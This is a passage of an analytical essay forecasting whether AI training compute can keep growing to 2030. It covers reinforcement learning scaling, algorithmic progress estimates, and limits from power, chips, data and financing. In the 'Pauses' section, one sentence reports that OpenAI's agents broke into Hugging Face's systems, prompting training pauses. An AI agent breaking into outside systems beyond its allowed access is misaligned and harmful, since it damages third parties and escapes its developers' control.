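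Ord's rate also conflicts with Epoch AI's. Ord equates tripling pretraining with a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning, whereas Epoch AI estimated that scaling either by the same factor helps about equally. The difference may be partly because Epoch's figure draws on the first jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, when a little reinforcement learning produced large gains, while Ord's draws on later progress.

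### What experiments with reinforcement learning found

The same month, a group largely from Meta published the first large public study of the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models to solve mathematics problems, and tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

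R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the rate before it.
- A is the ceiling, the rate the model would reach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve predicts well once training is under way. The group fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly forecast the success rate up to 100,000. But that is only a twofold extrapolation, whereas OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss with a 10,000-fold extrapolation. The run was also small by industry standards, since the 200,000 chips xAI used for Grok 4 provide 100,000 GPU-hours in thirty minutes.

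For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the curve levels off, whereas Ord's straight line keeps rising. B, which sets how steep the curve is, was about 2 for the group's own method in one comparison. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from a tenth to nine tenths of its possible gain. Further training can add only the last tenth, so almost all of a millionfold increase would be wasted.

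But developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it, although the model learned more slowly at first. A bigger model had a higher ceiling too, and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that did best with small compute budgets fell behind with large ones, so a graph like o1's may be a poor guide to what a different method could do.

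The advantage of the bigger model suggests pretraining and reinforcement learning work best together. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, a model's loss after pretraining predicted its final success rate very well. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by a roughly constant amount, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games.

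For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. With little pretraining, the models rarely found a correct line of play, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning helped less when the models had 16 tries at each puzzle and needed only one success. On this test, the larger models barely improved, and more pretraining often helped more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made a correct move likely that had been very unlikely before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

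A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. But the largest reinforcement learning budgets in the chess experiments were around 10²⁰ FLOP, about five million times less than Grok 4's training run, so the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning may be different at that scale. If the pattern still holds there, Ord's exchange rate isn't constant, because scaling up pretraining again would raise the return on every later unit of reinforcement learning.

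### Why a small stage can grow so fast

Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly because it started from very little. Khatri and colleagues report that o3 used more than ten times as much as o1, and Grok 4 had a similar increase over Grok 3. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes total training compute if pretraining stays the same.

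| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total budget, but the last requires almost as much compute as making the entire budget ten times larger. A stage that takes up a share *s* of the budget can outgrow the budget by a factor of at most 1/*s*, because its share can't exceed 100%. From DeepSeek's starting point, reinforcement learning can therefore make a one-off gain of about 28 times relative to the budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

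Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch therefore expected the pace to last not much more than another year. A chart that xAI presented with Grok 4 already showed the two stages using about the same amount of compute, though it gave no numbers. If Benjamin Todd is right that reinforcement learning took up most training compute by October 2026, its share can now at most double.

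Part of the rapid progress from 2024 to 2026 came from growth that developers could have only once. To keep up that pace, they would need a bigger total budget, better methods, or another training stage that starts small.

### The models of 2026

Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because the growth that needed little extra compute was ending and OpenAI was adding chips. Josh You was more cautious about pretraining alone, and told the publication Transformer that he did not expect a new run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

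The most capable models provide the least evidence about the value of scale. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 16 points above GPT-5 on the capabilities index. Without a figure for its training compute, outsiders can't tell whether that gain came from a larger run or from more reinforcement learning, better data or longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capability kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. This suggests the gains came from better methods and data, which raises the question of how quickly those improve.

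### How fast do methods improve?

The usual forecasts rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 2.8 times a year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. Over roughly a decade to 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess by Dario Amodei of 4 times a year and an estimate of 3 times a year from a study of prices.

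Other estimates are far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that it typically falls by a factor of 16 a year. Despite the title, its author expects a factor of about 20 over the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's survey found published estimates for pretraining ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. Its author's own guess for all of training is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

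These differences matter a great deal to a forecast of "two or three more turns". Over five years, methods that improve by a factor of 2.8 a year add 1.1 turns of a hundredfold each to those from hardware. A yearly factor of 10 adds 2.5 turns, and a factor of 16 adds 3.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count catch-up progress, which should be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can copy. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps followers, but it doesn't give leaders a way to build a model better than the teacher. Schmidt's forecast is about the leaders, so a catch-up rate probably overstates how fast they can expect to progress.

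Tests can also make newer models look better than they are, because developers may tune the models to popular benchmarks and the questions can leak into the training data. Readers of the MIRI analysis raised both points, and added that recent models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author counted such training as real algorithmic progress, but conceded that a comparison may be unfair if one model uses much more compute to answer.

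The statistical evidence is also weak. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model used, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for many years. Some estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of data points. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after correcting for such problems, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

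### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates usually also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, undid individual improvements from earlier years, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

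Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements cut compute by a factor of only 7.9 because their effects overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the group had not tested, including better data, brought the total to a factor of about 76, far below 22,000.

Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind all of today's large language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and broke down the total saving at that scale.

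| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Does the saving grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| From Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | No |
| Together | About 3,360 times | Mostly |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the overall rate is about 2.1 times a year.

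The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Nobody has trained an LSTM at the larger scale to check, and tuning one as carefully as developers now tune transformers might narrow the gap. But when the group varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the two changes still made up most of the progress it accounted for.

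Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had tested this possibility in 2024 with a version of their model in which the scaling exponents could change over time. They found that the changes were tiny and left them out. The conflict may come from the data. Among published models, newer ones are usually also larger, so a benefit of size can easily look like a benefit of date in a statistical fit. A controlled experiment separates the two, but it uses very small models.

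*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an estimate based on benchmark scores, makes the assumption explicit. It treats capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the height of the line. In the main estimate, all progress in methods raises b, so a better method helps every developer equally. If progress raises k instead, a better method helps more when a developer has more compute, and its benefit may look small in a trial that uses little compute.

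Better data could explain much of the progress without a change in architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and credited most of the improvement to data. However, they warned against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which leaves a gap in their account.

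But data and compute aren't fully separate either. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 450 million parameters, which would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly a million times less than GPT-4 took. The larger datasets of 2025 made far bigger runs worthwhile, but a developer without the compute for such runs could use only a fraction of the data.

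### Who gets the credit?

Forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that each would have contributed as much without the other. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls multiplying the two a misspecified model, because new methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. It offers an extreme alternative in which a better algorithm raises capability only if there is enough training compute to use it.

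If that alternative is even roughly right, no percentage split is correct. The transformer would have been only a modest improvement on the LSTM without the huge budgets of the 2020s, and those budgets would have produced much less progress without the transformer. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of ever larger models becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary transformers.

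This partly supports and partly weakens the "turns of the crank" argument. More compute would increase the gains from methods that developers already have, as Schmidt's confidence in scale implies. But forecasts that multiply fourfold hardware growth by threefold better methods have less independent support than they appear to, because slower hardware growth would also reduce the gains from better methods. The size of that reduction is uncertain, because the gains from GPT-4 to o3 came with less than a threefold increase in training compute. Scale-dependent pretraining methods can't explain much of those gains, and better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain most of them.

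## Can training compute keep growing until 2030?

Google DeepMind's safety team took its figure for 2030 from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The figure is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or two turns of the crank from GPT-4. The study examined four physical constraints and estimated the largest run that each would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
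|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Nine months of training at most | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected electricity to run short first and chips second. It thought that sustaining the growth until 2030 would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and it left open whether anyone would pay for one. Since 2024 the supply of electricity and chips has grown faster than Epoch assumed, so money now looks like the tighter limit.

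### Electricity

Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to be spread over three times as many days. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power only has to grow about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

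To see whether one developer could get that much power, Epoch projected that American data centre capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single run, which would give that run 8 gigawatts.

These projections now look low. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch expected the leading company to have a third of 30 gigawatts, or 10, in 2030, so OpenAI plans to reach that level three years earlier. The plan could slip, but outside forecasts are for OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would put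 OpenAI roughly on schedule.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site in Epoch's September 2026 ranking is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. The 1.1 gigawatts given for New Carlisle is higher, but it probably includes cooling as well as computing equipment. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, one site would pass 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

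Known construction plans are a little behind the trend. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI listed for that date is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. If Meta used all of Hyperion for nine months at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it could train a model with about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the run that Epoch thought feasible by 2030. To do the full run, a developer would need three such sites working together or one much larger site.

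Connecting to the grid may become the harder part. In 2024 Epoch found that new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years to connect, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Yet AI companies now go from empty land to an operating data centre in under two years, partly by working with developers who already control sites with large power connections. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Fluidstack spread one buildout over five sites for this reason. The supply of such sites is limited, so waits for new connections could matter more in 2029 than in 2025.

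Developers can also build their own power plants, which takes less than two years for gas or solar. The cost is bearable, since Epoch estimated that by 2030 the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplies. Schmidt's remark that electricity is AI's natural limit therefore makes sense if it refers to time and permits, but not if it refers to price.

### Chips and memory

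A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million. In 2024 that seemed far off, since analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The world's stock had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of those were new. The stock will pass 100 million in 2027 if annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, or in 2028 if they grow by 50% a year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

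An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers join in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited chip production in 2025. The 2024 study had identified the same two bottlenecks. Memory makers had nearly sold out until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting production lines for ordinary memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. The study also assumed that computing power per chip would grow by 44% a year. Together, those rates would multiply total computing power by 2.3 each year, close to the growth Epoch has since measured.

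Processors have been easier to obtain because AI began with a small share of chip factories' capacity. Epoch calculated that 2 million H100s would use about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of that class, so Nvidia could expand by taking over capacity that had been used for other products. Once that capacity runs out, growth will depend on new factories, which need highly specialised labour and a lot of capital. One participant in a 2025 discussion expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

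There are already signs that compute is scarce. Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry unable to buy enough compute to meet demand, even at record spending. Epoch also sees hints that growth in new capacity has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the figures.

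### Text and its substitutes

Data was the most uncertain constraint in the 2024 study. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed, about 30 times the largest known training set of the time. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow in proportion to data, so 30 times the data calls for 900 times the compute. That would allow a training run of at most 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what the 2030 run would need.

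Images and video could make up the difference. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image and each second is worth 22 tokens of text, together they add about 400 trillion tokens. But 22 was a central guess in a range from 2 to 290, and Epoch was unsure how much visual data would help a model reason.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that text will run out sooner than the Chinchilla rule implies. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models reach a given quality with less compute, but they need more text. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was the best ratio for Llama 3.1, twice Chinchilla's. Experiments suggest the best ratio is about six times as high for a model that uses one parameter in 32, so Nesov thinks it might be 240 tokens per active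 parameter. The table applies both ratios to the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Text needed at 240 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion tokens | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

The largest datasets disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Developers can also repeat text, though Nesov took limits of five to 15 passes from published experiments. If developers could assemble 100 trillion good tokens, 14 passes would supply the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run at the higher ratio. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need 28 passes at that ratio, or about eight at Chinchilla's.

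One reader objected that those experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion may already repeat itself in substance, since a model learns much the same thing from ten thousand descriptions of different churches, so repeating the dataset might stop helping after far fewer passes. Nesov answered that adding worse text instead can do more harm than repeating good text. In one of the experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it. Neither argument establishes how well repetition works for datasets as large as those considered here.

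Synthetic text could remove the limit, but generating it takes compute. A developer that wants a model with ten times the training compute of its current one can have the current model reason step by step as it writes, which takes about ten times as much compute per token. Epoch's earlier work suggests that the resulting text is as good as what a model with ten times the training compute would produce. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, and the current model has about a third as many parameters as the new one. Ten times a third times a third is about one, so writing the text takes roughly as much compute as training on it, and the total doubles. With compute growing fourfold a year, this delays the new model by six months.

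Epoch called this calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its ceiling. Nobody had shown that synthetic data works for pretraining at the largest scale, and models trained mostly on the output of other models can get worse. Synthetic data works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can throw out wrong answers.

Scarce text still limits pretraining, but developers are moving towards reinforcement learning, which lets them increase total training compute without more text. A model in reinforcement learning generates its own text as it attempts tasks, so the developer needs problems with checkable answers instead of more human writing. In 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that this training was useful beyond a modest amount. If Benjamin Todd is right that it now takes most training compute, developers have found it useful in much larger amounts.

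### How long a run can last

Communication delays are a distant limit on training compute. Chips must finish processing one batch of text and adjust the model before they start the next, even if more hardware is available. Within a batch, each layer of the model needs the output of the layer before it. Epoch put the minimum delay at about 110 microseconds per layer for chips in one server, and about 400 for a very large cluster. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size these delays alone would fill a nine-month training run. Epoch estimated that this happens at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the run it thought feasible by 2030.

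Spreading a run over distant data centres makes little difference to this. A signal takes 110 milliseconds to travel twice around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. That allows about 240 million adjustments in 300 days, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if the links can carry the data.

The length of the training run is a much nearer limit. Training times have been growing by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI credits this with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. (On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4 times a year is closer to a quarter of the total growth of 4 times a year.) Developers can't lengthen runs forever, because chips and methods improve during a run, and past a certain length a rival who starts later with better tools ends up with a better model. Epoch estimates that length at 8.6 months (interval 6 to 14) and expects training times to reach it around May 2027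 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

If training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow 2.9 times a year instead of four. After three years, developers would have 2.7 times less compute than if the trend had continued, unless they buy more chips to compensate. Competition may keep runs shorter than nine months. If a new generation makes a model obsolete five months after release, as Schmidt's October interview suggested, few developers will want to spend nine months training one.

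### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov's main argument in *Slowdown After 2028* is that rapid growth in training compute depends on growth in spending. The amount of compute each dollar buys grows only about 1.4 times a year, so if developers stop increasing their spending, training compute can grow no faster than that.

Nesov compares the clusters on which developers train their largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. He expected the Abilene site in Texas, which OpenAI uses, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would give it about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 cluster, an increase of 3.55 times a year. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, compared with $22–28 billion for Abilene. If costs kept rising at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030,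 which he thought could not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

The same numbers can be used to estimate the cost of each further turn of the crank. Nesov estimates that Abilene could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of one turn from GPT-4. The table's figures assume that Abilene costs $25 billion, that hardware becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, and that each turn takes four years. The last column shows when a developer that never spends more than $140 billion on a system would reach each turn.

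| Turns from GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the system, if built on schedule | Date with spending capped at $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ | $12 billion in 2026 | 2026 |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁹ | $325 billion in 2030 | About 2033 |
| 3 | 2 × 10³¹ | $8.5 trillion in 2034 | About 2046 |

The second turn costs roughly what Epoch expected in 2024, while the third costs about 8% of the world's annual output. If spending is capped, each turn after the second takes nearly 14 years. Nesov similarly argues that systems may grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 but would then need 22 more years to do so again.

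Abilene is growing roughly on the schedule he expected. According to Epoch AI's data from mid-2026, it had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May and is due to have a million in November, compared with the 1.1 million he expected. But his cost estimates may be too low. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice his figure for Abilene.

He also assumed 16-bit arithmetic and training runs of three and a half months, which lower his estimate. With 8-bit arithmetic and nine months of training, as in Epoch's more generous case, his $140 billion system of 2028 could provide about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So even if spending stopped growing in 2028, a developer might still complete the second turn by 2030. But each of these gains can be made only once, so the third turn would be as far away as before.

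Readers raised two other objections, which would shorten the slow period but not remove it. One reader expected competition to remove most of Nvidia's very large profit margins, making data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% reduction would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader thought he should count chips instead of dollars. That reader estimated that each year factories would make 1.3 times as many chips and each chip would be 1.2 times as good, so compute would grow 1.56 times a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

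*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a more gradual version of the argument. It forecasts training systems of only 2 gigawatts in 2028, and 5 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031. By then each leading company would be spending at least $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training, and training compute would grow only slightly faster than hardware gets cheaper.

### Can revenue pay for more?

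AI might become the commercial success that Nesov's argument rules out. In 2024 Epoch suggested that early evidence of this would be models like GPT-5 earning over $20 billion in their first year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, six months after it released GPT-5, though that figure included all its products. Epoch's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth has sped up as the companies have become larger.

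Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Nesov's trend required growth of only 2.35 times a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates that Anthropic plans to spend much more.

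Investors have also lent against future revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Another $15.2 billion of the debt is paying for five data centres. Epoch concludes from this that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

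That seems right for the next year or two, but much of the lending relied on other companies' credit. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. Lenders without Broadcom's protection, who are also last in line for repayment, asked for 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Both guarantors profit from the chips the loans pay for, so if demand for AI fell, they would lose sales just as the guarantees came due.

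Annualised revenue projects a recent month or so over a full year, so it overstates actual income if growth slows. Many of the revenue figures also come from press reports. Not all of this revenue is profit. Compute alone would consume most of the $105 billion, at $50 billion a year for OpenAI and nearly $40 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch considers that pace, which would mean 80-fold growth over a full year, almost certainly unsustainable.

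Even if the two companies can pay, the rest of the industry has to supply them. Five large technology companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) do much of the building. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected their capital spending for 2026 at about $770 billion. Epoch also expected this spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth depends on borrowing or savings.

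At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, so they can grow faster than total supply for a few more years. In a simple illustration from Epoch, they begin with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can't grow faster than the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would require total AI spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030.

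Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch reasons from the supply of chips and Nesov from the cost of a training system, but both expect the present pace to end around 2028 to 2030 unless that happens. Strong revenue makes the second turn of the crank more likely, but the third would require AI to have already transformed the economy.

### How much of the compute goes into training?

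These totals cover everything a developer does with its chips, including training its main models, running thousands of smaller experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024 research received a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

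The 2024 study assumed that a leading company could put 80% of its compute into one training run, which would be 26% of all AI compute. Actual runs seem to use far less. OpenAI had about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research and a final training run took a quarter of that half, the run used 1.5% of the world's total. The quarter is an illustrative figure, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real one.

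This may explain why no developer has disclosed a run much larger than Grok 4's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Using half of them for four months, it could have trained a model with about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times Grok 4's total. Using an eighth of them, it could have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had enough chips for one full turn of the crank from GPT-4, but it would have had to stop most of its experiments to use them for that run.

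How a developer divides its compute is a less rigid limit than the supply of electricity or chips, because a developer that badly wanted a larger training run could move more of its chips to it. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, which produce the better methods that have driven much of recent progress, and for serving users, which produces the revenue that pays for the next cluster. User demand also appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to meet it.

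Newer hardware relieves some of the pressure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because recent chips have better memory and faster links. Growth in total supply also makes a large training run easier to accommodate. If the world had 400 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a run that needed 20 million would use 5% of them. That is a much smaller share than the study assumed, but three times the share in the OpenAI illustration.

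### Pauses

The 2024 forecasts left out the possibility that developers might choose to stop training. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause in training OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

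By mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on Epoch's index, so the pause had not kept new models from the public for long. It is unclear from that release when OpenAI resumed full training, or how much of the model it had trained beforehand. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week pause leaves a developer with about 5% less compute than it would otherwise have reached, and a six-month pause leaves it with half. The pauses so far have therefore hardly affected the outlook for 2030, but a long one, or a rule that imposed one on every developer, would matter as much as a shortage of chips.

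## What if compute growth slows, or AI speeds up AI research?

Forecasts that count turns of the crank assume a steady pace. Growth in compute may slow around 2028 to 2030, when costs could exceed revenue, and each turn would then take longer. AI systems may also do so much of the research on new models that methods improve faster than before, which would shorten the turns.

### A model of slower compute

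Better methods supply much of the growth in effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that slower hardware growth would also slow progress on methods, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

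The model has two equations. The first makes METR's 50% time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is an unknown function. The second equation, which economists use for research in general, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments.
- λ sets how much extra experiments help.
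- β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

More experiments speed up progress in methods, but that progress slows as new ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency (A) settles at λ/β times that rate. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so efficiency grows nearly as fast as experiment compute. If experiment compute stopped growing, progress in methods would gradually fade.

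Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months and research compute grew at a roughly constant rate, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

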